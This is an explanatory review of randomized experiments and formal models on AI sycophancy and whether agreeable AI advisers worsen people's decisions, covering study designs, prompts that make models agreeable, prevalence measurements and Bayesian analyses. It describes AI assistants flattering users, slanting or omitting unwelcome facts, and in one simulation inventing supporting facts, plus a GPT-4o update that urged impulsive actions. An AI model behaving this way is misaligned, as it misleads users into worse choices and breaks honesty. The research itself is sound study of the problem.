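# Do agreeable AI advisers worsen people's decisions? The evidence from randomized experiments

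## What is being tested, and by what kinds of experiment

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to agree with their users. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement, validation or flattery goes beyond what the facts warrant. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put the number of people using ChatGPT at a billion a week, many of whom ask about money, health, work or law. In 2025 and 2026, economists, psychologists and computer scientists ran randomized experiments to find out whether an agreeable adviser leaves people worse off than a candid one or no adviser.

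A man with $15,000 in savings is leaning towards spending $12,000 of it on a used camper van, which he expects to earn him $8,000 a year in rent. He describes the plan to an AI assistant, which replies that demand for van holidays is strong, that $8,000 sounds right and that he has clearly thought this through. He then tries a different assistant, which estimates the income at nearer $5,000 and mentions insurance, repairs and the empty winter months. He might buy the van after either conversation, and he might be right to. Whether the flattering assistant harmed him depends on what he would have done without it, and nobody can observe the same man making the same decision with and without it.

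Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate the behaviour with two conversations about intermittent fasting. The AI says the evidence is encouraging when a user suggests that science backs the diet, but it tells a user who suggests the diet is a fad that he is right to be sceptical, since studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. The replies don't contradict each other, because fasting could help without helping more than any other diet, so neither user has much chance of noticing that the reply was slanted towards his view.

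### Substance and manner

Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most would apply the term to a model that bends towards a user's claims or opinions, even by subtle means such as selective framing, but they were split on whether softened feedback and a reassuring tone qualify. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score models, also measure different behaviours. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic covered by ELEPHANT, which looks for validation and evasiveness in personal advice.

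For experiments on decisions, the useful distinction is between substance (the facts, the numbers and the choice of which arguments to raise) and manner (praise, warmth and reassurance). In *AI Sycophancy*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, LaMontagne describes a research group there that makes the same distinction, using the terms "numerical" and "verbal" sycophancy, and is varying both in a randomized study of how people use AI advice. The van buyer's first assistant confirmed the $8,000 figure and added a compliment, but an assistant could also give the $5,000 figure kindly or confirm the $8,000 without any warmth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates the behaviours using the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. Repeating the wrong answer is sycophantic agreement, while flattering the user is sycophantic praise. Ye and colleagues cite evidence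 that researchers can separately adjust a model's tendency to agree and its tendency to praise.

Cheng and Reshidi define sycophancy exactly for advice that is a number. Let *t* be the model's best estimate minus the user's belief, and *r(t)* the estimate the model reports minus the user's belief. The report is sycophantic when |*r(t)*| < |*t*| and exaggerated when |*r(t)*| > |*t*|. The van buyer expects an income of $8,000, so if the model's best estimate is $5,000, *t* is −$3,000. A reply of $6,500 is sycophantic, $5,000 is truthful and $3,500 is exaggerated. The definition doesn't depend on the van's true income, so a model that reports a badly mistaken estimate unchanged is wrong but not sycophantic.

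Arguments are harder to score than numbers. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations relevant to the choices in their experiment, then checked whether the chatbot raised a consideration more often with people who already leaned toward the choice it supported. They scored agreement and flattery separately, on nine-point scales.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts warmth, empathy and genuine agreement as sycophantic only when they deprive the user of independent judgement or a correction he needed. If the van buyer's figure is right, an agreeable assistant and a candid one will both confirm it. Agreement can worsen a choice mainly when the user starts out wrong, so how much harm a study can find depends heavily on the share of wrong starting points in it.

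### The assistants under comparison

An experiment compares groups of people, called arms, that receive different treatments. Studies in this area use six types of arm, though hardly any study has all six.

| Arm | What happens in it | The van buyer's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable assistant | Instructions or training make the assistant support the user's view | It confirms $8,000 and congratulates him |
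| Candid assistant | The assistant judges the view on its merits and says so when it disagrees | It puts the income at $5,000, but would have confirmed a sound figure |
| Neutral assistant | The assistant sets out several views without taking a side | It lists reasons to buy and reasons to wait |
| Challenging assistant | The assistant questions the view whatever its merits | It presses him on the risks even if the van is a bargain |
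| Default assistant | The model works as users ordinarily meet it, with no instruction about agreement | It varies by model, and often leans towards agreeing |
| No-AI control | People decide without any assistant | He decides alone |

Candid assistants differ from challenging ones, though readers of this literature often confuse the two. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed their candid assistant to evaluate claims on their merits, to hold its position under pushback unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and not to be contrarian. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) designed a challenging assistant to question users' views and offer counterarguments, and a neutral one to present several perspectives without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing.

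The default assistant is itself somewhat agreeable, so it isn't a neutral baseline. On one standard test, Naveed and Fain found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no added instruction sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the candid version and 89.5% for a strongly agreeable one. The measured effect of agreeableness therefore depends on the comparison arm. Only the no-AI control can show whether the van buyer would have decided better without an assistant.

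### Why chance has to pick the assistant

Experiments assign assistants at random because people who already use agreeable ones differ from people who use candid ones in ways that could affect their decisions. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one. Those participants were more likely to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. If those who picked the challenging assistant later made better decisions, that might be because people who seek objective advice make better decisions whichever assistant they use.

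Users also influence how much agreement they get. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of users' messages in controlled tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Direct questions drew the least sycophancy. According to the institute, models also appear to infer how committed a user is, and agree more with users who seem more committed. So a van buyer who is already nearly sure will get more agreement and will also be more likely to buy the van, even if the agreement has no effect on him.

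Random assignment prevents people's traits from determining which assistant they get. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, explains the logic using two potential outcomes for each person, *Y*(1) with the treatment and *Y*(0) without it. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. If a coin toss decides who gets the agreeable assistant, the groups will be alike on average in conviction, wealth and taste for flattery, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].

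Random assignment alone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Participants must also stick to their assigned group, stay to the end and not affect one another's results. People in the no-AI control group who open ChatGPT in another tab can distort the comparison, as can people who quit because the candid assistant annoyed them.

### What the researchers measure

An assistant can improve one outcome while harming another, so four outcomes need separate treatment. Decision quality is how close a choice comes to a standard fixed in advance, such as a correct answer, a payoff or a later result. For the van buyer, the standard might be his bank balance two years later. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 95% sure of plans that work out half the time is badly calibrated. Learning is what people can do afterwards without the assistant, and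 satisfaction is how they rate the advice and whether they would come back for more.

Many studies record something else again: how far people moved. The usual measure in research on advice is the weight of advice,

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The van buyer starts at $8,000, hears $5,000 from the candid assistant and settles on $7,250. He has moved $750 of the $3,000 towards the advice, so the weight is 0.25. It would be zero if he had ignored the advice and one if he had adopted it fully, and it can also fall outside that range. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), if people average the two figures according to how precise they think each one is, a weight of *w* implies that they treat the advice as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. On that assumption, the van buyer treats the advice as one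 third as precise as his own estimate. He moved somewhat less than people usually do. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones.

The weight of advice is a poor measure for agreeable assistants. Suppose the buyer first estimates $8,000, the assistant replies $7,900, and the buyer, rounding down, writes $7,700. His weight of advice is 3, though he has barely changed his estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, points out that if the assistant repeats the user's own estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. It also notes that moving halfway towards an adviser is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent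 of one's own first estimate. An agreeable assistant bases its estimate partly on the user's, so a buyer who splits the difference is partly averaging his own estimate with itself. Agreement may also make him surer of his figure without changing it, an effect the weight of advice does not measure.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much an outcome typically varies between people, and is used as a common unit for effects. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD raises an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

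### From imagined dilemmas to real decisions

Randomized studies vary widely in how closely they resemble a decision that somebody has to live with. Vignettes, which are short invented situations, resemble one the least. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about a quarrel and an AI's reply to it, then answer as though the quarrel were their own. In a companion experiment, 800 people chatted live with an assistant about a conflict from their own past. Agreeable replies made people in both experiments judge themselves more in the right on a seven-point scale, by 2.07 points for the vignettes (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) and 1.03 points for the live chats (0.81 to 1.26).

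Those intervals are far from overlapping, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Some of the gap may come from the material, because the vignettes used only quarrels in which a crowd of readers had found the narrator at fault. Still, the vignettes alone would have suggested an effect twice as large as the one found in conversation. Even the live experiment measured only what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

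Paid online tasks give decisions real consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 participants say which way they were leaning, either talk to a chatbot or not, and then make a choice that usually affected how much money they received. In one task, people divided a sum between a savings account and a real investment fund, and received whatever it was worth a year later.

Economists sort such studies by a scheme from Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*. It rests on six factors: the subject pool, the information that subjects bring with them, the commodity, the task, the stakes and the surroundings. List condenses these to who takes part, whether the setting is natural and whether people know that someone is studying them, which yields four types:

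- In a laboratory experiment, whoever is convenient to recruit does a task of the researcher's making. Paid volunteers decide about an imaginary van.
- An artefactual field experiment keeps the made-up task but recruits the people of interest, so actual van shoppers decide about the imaginary van.
- In a framed field experiment, van shoppers who have agreed to join a study get a randomly chosen assistant for the purchase they were going to make anyway.
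- In a natural field experiment, a van marketplace randomly varies its shopping assistant and records the sales, and the customers never know.

The framed and natural types are field experiments in the full sense, because people make decisions they would have made anyway in their usual setting. A study on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, normally counts as a laboratory experiment in List's scheme, even when the sample matches the census on age, sex and race. People who sign up for paid tasks differ from people of the same age, sex and race who decline.

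List writes the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in the natural setting as a sum:

τ(lab) − τ° = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P.

The terms stand for the wrong population (S), the artificial environment (E), awareness of being studied (A) and self-selection into the study (P). Recruiting the right people removes S, a natural task removes E, and only an experiment that participants do not know about removes A and P. For surveys, List adds a term for the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. The evidence he reviews shows that this gap is larger for generous or public-spirited acts than for private purchases, and apologising belongs with the generous acts. If people overstate their willingness to apologise equally in both arms, the overstatement cancels out of the comparison, but they may not overstate it equally.

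Most research on sycophancy tests models on fixed prompts, without users. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the evaluations it reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy. Studies that assign people to more or less agreeable assistants usually consist of a single online session in which paid participants report their opinions, their confidence or their view of the assistant. Fewer studies involve real choices with money at stake, and fewer include a control group without AI, an omission Conlon and Schwardmann criticize in earlier work. Long studies are rarer still. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to an AI discussed their own dilemmas with it every other day.

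Field experiments that vary an AI adviser's agreeableness and then record a real decision are the rarest kind. Most randomized trials in workplaces, clinics and schools vary whether people have AI at all, so they cannot isolate the effect of agreeableness.

AI companies are well placed to fill this gap because they routinely run A/B tests, which give a random subset of users a new version of a product. List classes such tests as natural field experiments. OpenAI ran one before it released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and that the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing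 it three days after the release. None of the measures OpenAI lists would have shown what users went on to decide.

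## How an assistant is made agreeable in an experiment

Academic researchers usually change an existing model's behaviour with a system prompt, because they can't release a new version of ChatGPT to a random tenth of its users, as OpenAI can. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that participants don't see. Two arms of an experiment can therefore use the same model and interface, and differ by as little as one sentence in the prompt.

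### From the prompt to the conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann used two prompts that differed by one sentence. The baseline prompt sets up a friendly chat about a decision, mentions that the chat is part of a research study and asks for replies of about two sentences. For the more sycophantic arm, they added an instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". The model can follow this instruction without asserting anything false or hiding a drawback.

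Such an instruction can only work if the model knows which way the person leans, so participants stated their leaning before they were randomly assigned to no chat, the baseline assistant or the more sycophantic one. In the chat arms, the conversation opened with a prewritten message that described the task and the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it, but only 14% did. They chatted for between two and a half and four minutes. Each person did ten tasks, three or four in each arm, without knowing how the assistants differed. The opening message probably increased agreement in both chat arms, since Dubois and colleagues found that models agree less with users who simply ask a question.

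In one task, participants decided how many tedious counting jobs to take on for pay. One participant in the baseline arm was leaning towards many jobs, and the assistant replied that more jobs would earn more money but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. Another participant, in the more sycophantic arm, was leaning towards few jobs. The assistant called this sensible, agreed that tedious work is draining and never mentioned the lost pay.

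Cheng and colleagues used much blunter prompts for their live chats about personal conflicts. They told the agreeable assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other assistant got the same prompt, except that it was to treat the actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both assistants were to take their assigned view whatever the user had done, and to keep a polite and empathic tone.

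A neutral assistant was harder to build than an agreeable one. Ibrahim and colleagues made GPT-4o sycophantic with a system prompt alone. The neutral version took two steps, because models tend to validate users even without instructions to agree. The model wrote a reply, and a second call to a model removed any validating language. For the challenging version, the researchers inserted a made-up exchange into the hidden history, in which the user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions. In their three-week study, they also chose topics where the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. More people start out wrong on such topics, so agreement is more likely to do harm there than in a random sample of conversations.

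### Measuring the dose

A prompt may not change an assistant's behaviour as intended, so researchers need a manipulation check, a measurement of whether the arms differed. Conlon and Schwardmann had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read all 10,019 conversations and mark which considerations the assistant had raised. In the two conversations about counting jobs, it found three considerations for the participant's leaning and three against it in the baseline chat, a supporting share of 50%. In the more sycophantic chat, it found three for and none against, a share of 100%, though the average shares for the two conditions are closer together.

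| Measure | Baseline | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of considerations that support the participant's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Extra chance that the assistant raises a consideration when it suits the leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| The same, in the first reply only | 23 points | 66 points |
| Assistant's words per conversation | 168 | 161 |
| Length of the conversation | 3.0 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

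With a supporting share of 62%, an assistant gives about 1.6 considerations that support the participant's leaning for every one that opposes it. With a share of 77%, it gives about 3.4. The first reply has its own row because participants steer the rest of the conversation. Someone who keeps listing reasons to buy a van will hear more about those reasons from any assistant. The first replies answer a fixed set of 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 tasks, so participants can't have caused the difference between the arms in these replies.

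To check the machine's ratings, Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants rate 160 of the conversations. Two humans agreed on whether the assistant had raised a given consideration 73% of the time, and the machine's ratings matched a human's 79% of the time. Much of this agreement could be expected by chance. The humans marked about 31% of considerations as present, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Ratings of flattery were even less consistent, with a correlation of only 0.22 between two human raters.

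Errors of this size have little effect on a comparison of averages over 5,000 conversations per arm, provided they are similar in both arms. They matter more when researchers link a single conversation's score to the choice that followed. The human raters confirmed that the arms differed, scoring the more sycophantic chats 1.16 points higher on agreement and 0.69 points higher on flattery, on nine-point scales. The gaps in the machine's scores were 0.68 and 0.63.

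Researchers can also ask users how sycophantic the chatbot seemed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire for this, on which people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 SD above less sycophantic ones, a very large gap. A check that asked only about bias, however, could miss a strong manipulation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective and found them in 7% of reflections from the agreeable arm and 8% from the other.

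### How agreeable ordinary models are

To compare the assistants in their experiment with the models people ordinarily use, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages, with the baseline prompt, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. The baseline assistant was more sycophantic than 73.5% of these models, and the more sycophantic assistant exceeded them all. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024. The estimated change is −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

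That comparison covers first replies to economic questions, and about 27% of the replies contained no consideration for or against. Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as 50% supporting, which pulls the models' scores towards the middle and makes the models look more alike. They also had to use a newer rating model for models added after April 2026, which could hide a small trend or create one. The instruction to be brief doesn't seem to be a problem. Without it, the baseline assistant's first replies doubled in length, but the supporting share fell only from 64.3% to 62.3%. Removing the mention of a research study made just as little difference.

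The best-known figure on prevalence comes from the version of Cheng and colleagues' study that *Science* published in March 2026. According to its abstract, 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That wording understates the detailed results for general advice questions, where the human rate was 39.1% and the models ranged from 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The models therefore affirmed users 2.2 times as often as people did, or about 120% more often. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only about 58%, well below any model's. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the average gap is about 48 points and the chart in *Science* plots differences from the 39% human rate.

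The size of the gap between models and humans also depends on which replies are counted. Cheng and colleagues excluded replies that took no explicit stance, which removed 57% to 86% of replies, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones. This was reasonable because two trained annotators could reliably separate affirming from non-affirming replies, but not implicit support from neutrality. When all replies are counted, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user in 19% of cases and humans did so in 12%, while two of the 11 models were roughly level with humans or below them. Most models still affirm more than people do, but the factor of 2.2 applies only to replies that take an explicit stance.

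The human replies came from advice columnists and from popular answers on the forum Reddit, all written by strangers for an audience, and a friend might affirm more. Affirmation isn't always sycophantic, because some of the users were presumably right. A harder test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate on this test was 0% because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts with that verdict. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the percentages describe models that companies have since replaced, though Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison gives no sign that newer models lean toward the user any less.

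By these measurements, Conlon and Schwardmann's agreeable arm is more sycophantic than any assistant on the market, and their baseline is close to ordinary. When Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the conversation histories from their live chats, both models endorsed users about as often as the agreeable assistant had. So in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the agreeable arm resembles what people already use, and the disapproving arm is the unusual one.

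### Choosing the comparison

Suppose researchers assign van buyers to four groups and record how many in each make the choice that leaves them better off two years later. The numbers below are invented.

| Arm | Buyers who choose well | Agreeable arm minus this arm |
|---|---|---|
| Candid assistant | 70% | −12 points |
| Default assistant | 64% | −6 points |
| Agreeable assistant | 58% | |
| No-AI control | 55% | +3 points |

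Comparing only the candid and agreeable arms would show that agreeableness spoils 12 decisions in every 100. Replacing the candid assistant with the default one would halve the measured harm, because the default already leans towards agreeing. Comparing the agreeable assistant with no assistant would show that it helps, because in this example even a flattering assistant gives enough useful information to outweigh its slant. All three results would be correct. A company deciding how to train its model needs the comparison with the candid arm, while a buyer deciding whether to consult an ordinary chatbot at all needs the comparison between the default arm and the no-AI control, which shows a gain of 9 points here.

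An assistant that always objects is a poor comparison for one that always agrees. If 60% of van buyers have sound plans, the assistant that always agrees is wrong with 40% of them and the one that always objects is wrong with 60%. The agreeable assistant could then look like the better adviser, and the ranking would flip if most of the plans were bad. The comparison also doesn't show which assistant changed outcomes such as feeling in the right. A one-point gap between the groups could arise because agreement raised people's ratings by a point, because objection lowered them by a point, or through some mixture of the two.

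This problem affects Cheng and colleagues' live chats, for which they sought ambiguous conflicts where reasonable arguments could support either party. It is less serious in their vignettes, where the objecting reply matched the verdict of a crowd of readers and so was close to what a candid assistant would have said. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues address the same problem with their second editing step, and they chose a neutral comparison to separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of a missing challenge.

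Rathje and colleagues compared three chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*: one with no special prompt, one instructed to validate people's political beliefs and one instructed to challenge them. Using the ordinary chatbot as a baseline lets researchers see which of the two instructed chatbots affected people, though the ordinary chatbot may itself tend to agree with the user.

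### Keeping tone, length and information equal

If the agreeable assistant is also warmer, nobody can tell whether people followed it because it agreed with them or because it was pleasant. Prompts tend to change both agreement and warmth. The chatbots in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* differed by 2.17 SD on uncritical agreement, but also by 1.85 SD on obsequiousness and 0.46 SD on excitement. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra sentence raised flattery as well as agreement in all 30 tasks. Giving both arms the same instructions on tone helps, but an assistant that has to condemn someone politely will probably still seem colder than one that approves.

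A better solution is to vary what the assistant says separately from how it says it. For their vignettes, Cheng and colleagues took replies in which GPT-4o had sided with the narrator of a quarrel and had the model rewrite them to reach the opposite verdict in the same style. They then produced a second version of every reply in the tone of a close friend, so each quarrel had four replies, agreeing or objecting in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. The friendly tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt, so warmth probably does not explain the effect of agreement in that experiment. Rathje and colleagues also separated one-sided facts from validation. The facts accounted for the more extreme and more certain attitudes in their study, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment.

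Reply length is easier to control. Longer replies have room for more arguments and keep people thinking for longer, but the two assistants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment wrote nearly the same number of words. However, the more sycophantic assistant stated fewer checkable facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often. If people make worse decisions after using it, the cause could be its slant or simply the lack of information.

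Part of that loss is sycophancy, because leaving out unwelcome facts is one way of agreeing. An assistant might omit the cost of insuring the van because the buyer wouldn't like it, or because a compliment has used up one of its two sentences. In the second case, a longer reply would solve the problem. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both arms the same number of facts and varying only which side the facts support.

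## How agreement enters a user's judgement

An agreeable adviser can mislead users who believe it and give little useful information to those who don't. Economists and cognitive scientists have modelled both problems mathematically, mostly assuming that users follow Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief.

### One answer about one venture

Suppose a user is tempted by a venture that is as likely to be good as bad. It will earn her $100 if it is good and cost her $150 if it is bad, so she should invest only if the chance that it's good exceeds 60%. Without advice she should stay out, which earns her nothing. A candid adviser calls 80% of good ventures "good", along with 30% of bad ones. An agreeable adviser, which can tell that she wants to invest, calls 95% of good ventures "good" and 75% of bad ones. (All these numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the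 chance that the venture really is good once the adviser has said so:

candid: (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.73

agreeable: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.56

With the candid adviser, a user invests when it says "good" and gains 0.5 × 0.80 × $100 − 0.5 × 0.30 × $150 = $17.50 on average. When the agreeable adviser says "good", the chance that the investment is good is only 56%, which is too low to justify investing. A user who knows her adviser is agreeable therefore never invests and gains nothing. If she mistakes it for a candid adviser, she believes the chance is 73%, invests, and loses $8.75 on average.

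Discounting the advice therefore saves her from the loss, but leaves her no better off than having no adviser. A hypothetical example with 1,000 ventures shows why she can't recover the missing $17.50. Both advisers privately sort the ventures into strong, doubtful and weak, and differ only in what they say about the doubtful ones.

| Private view | Good ventures | Bad ventures | Chance of being good | Candid adviser says | Agreeable adviser says |
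|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 150 | 73% | "good" | "good" |
| Doubtful | 75 | 225 | 25% | "bad" | "good" |
| Weak | 25 | 125 | 17% | "bad" | "bad" |

The agreeable adviser says "good" about 850 ventures, of which 550 are strong and 300 are doubtful. Even a user who knows every figure in the table can't tell which group her venture is in, because the adviser gives both the same answer. Discounting the praise lowers her estimate of the chance that her venture is strong, but she would need a more detailed answer to tell the two groups apart.

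The agreeable adviser is better for some decisions, however. It rarely says "bad", and when it does the chance of a good venture is only 17%, compared with 22% after a "bad" from the candid adviser. If a bad venture cost only $25, the user should invest unless the chance of a good one was below 20%, so only the agreeable adviser's "bad" would stop her. She would average about $38.10 with the agreeable adviser and $37.50 with the candid one. The agreeable adviser is worse for her in the original example because there she should stay out unless she hears strong evidence in favour.

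### Subtracting the slant

Numerical advice can be easier to correct than a verdict. In a model that Conlon and Schwardmann set out in an appendix, the AI has an honest but imperfect estimate *s* and reports

*m* = *s* + *βd*,

where *d* is +1 for a user who leans towards a higher number and −1 for one who leans towards a lower number, and *β* is the size of the slant. A rational user subtracts the slant she expects, *β̄*, and then averages the result with her own estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

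Take two people who are thinking of renting out the same van. One expects $8,000 a year and the other $2,000, while the AI's honest estimate is $5,000. If it slants its answers by $1,000, it tells the optimist $6,000 and the pessimist $4,000. If both of them expect exactly that, they both work back to $5,000. Suppose they give it the same weight as their own figure. They end up at $6,500 and $3,500, and the gap between them has halved from $6,000 to $3,000. In general,

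change in the gap = *w* [2(*β* − *β̄*) − Δ*μ*],

where Δ*μ* is the original gap and *w* is the weight on the corrected advice. When the slant is what users expect, the first term is zero and the advice pulls them together, however large the slant is. If the AI instead slants by $2,000 while they still expect $1,000, the gap shrinks only to $4,000. A naive user, who expects too little slant, makes the same kind of mistake with an ordinary assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann offer the model as an explanation of why slanted advice brought people's choices closer together in their experiment.

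The correction works best when the slant is predictable. The weight on the advice is

*w* = *σ*ᵤ² / (*σ*ᵤ² + *σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²),

where the three variances describe the uncertainty in the user's own estimate, in the AI's estimate and in the slant. An erratic flatterer has a large *σ*ᵦ², so even a perfect reasoner gets less out of its advice. There are reasons to expect slant to vary. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline assistant gave significantly more supporting than opposing considerations in 23 of their 30 tasks, but significantly more opposing ones in one task. Cheng and Reshidi predict variation between topics from a model in which agreement itself earns the company nothing. The company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and users sometimes check the answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to shade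 some answers towards what users already believe, by an amount that depends on how reliable the AI is on that topic. A user who has learned how much to discount advice about recipes may therefore be wrong about how much to discount advice about tax.

In the model, slant is also something added to an honest answer, which a user can correct for by subtracting it. But if an assistant leaves out the insurance bill, the van buyer has no figure for it to adjust.

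### Examples drawn from the user's own theory

Some users don't suspect a slant at all. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to such a user when she reasons perfectly but mistakes the adviser's examples for a fair sample of the world. She is trying to discover a rule. After seeing some initial data *d*₀, she gives each candidate rule *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She tells the adviser one candidate, *h*\*, which she picks at random according to those probabilities. The adviser replies with an example *d*₁, and she updates:

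*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The user's belief in a rule grows if that rule made the example more likely than the competing rules did. An unbiased adviser ignores *h*\* and draws its examples from the real process. Each example adds log *p*(*d* | *h*) to a rule's total score, and over many examples the rule that best predicts the real process gets the highest score. If the true rule is among her candidates, her belief in it approaches certainty.

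A sycophantic adviser draws its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*) instead, so they illustrate whatever she has just proposed. Her average belief after one such example, taken over all the rules she might have named and all the examples she might have received, is

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = Σ over *d*₁ of { *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ over *h*′ of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀) } × { Σ over *h*\* of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*₀) }.

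The first pair of braces contains Bayes' rule, and the second contains the probability that this adviser produces the example *d*₁. That probability equals the denominator in the first pair, so the two cancel and leave Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The probabilities of all possible examples add up to one, so the result is *p*(*h* | *d*₀), exactly what she believed before she asked.

Individual users' beliefs can change a lot while that average stays the same. Suppose a user has seen the numbers 2-4-6. She gives 80% to the narrow rule "even numbers rising by two" and 20% to the broad rule "any three even numbers", which is the true one. Suppose also that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. If she names the narrow rule, the sycophantic adviser offers a sequence such as 8-10-12. That sequence was ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so her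 belief in it rises from 80% to 98%. If she names the broad rule, nine examples in ten will break the narrow rule and reduce her belief in it to zero, while the tenth will raise it to 98%. Across 100 such users, the average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%, but 82 of them are now 98% sure of that false rule. An unbiased adviser would have cut the average to about 10%.

With more rounds, nearly all of these users become certain of one of the two rules, but only 20% settle on the true one, which matches the 20% probability they gave it at the start. The result would be worse if users always named the rule they favoured, because the adviser would then never illustrate the other one.

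### Long conversations

Chatbot users can also influence the replies they get, and each reply changes what they say next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this feedback in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain cases in which people became dangerously sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. They cite the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 such cases.

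The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, picking each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. It reports one fact to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

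An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. The parameter *π* is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. If she changes her mind, the chatbot supports her new opinion, since it isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

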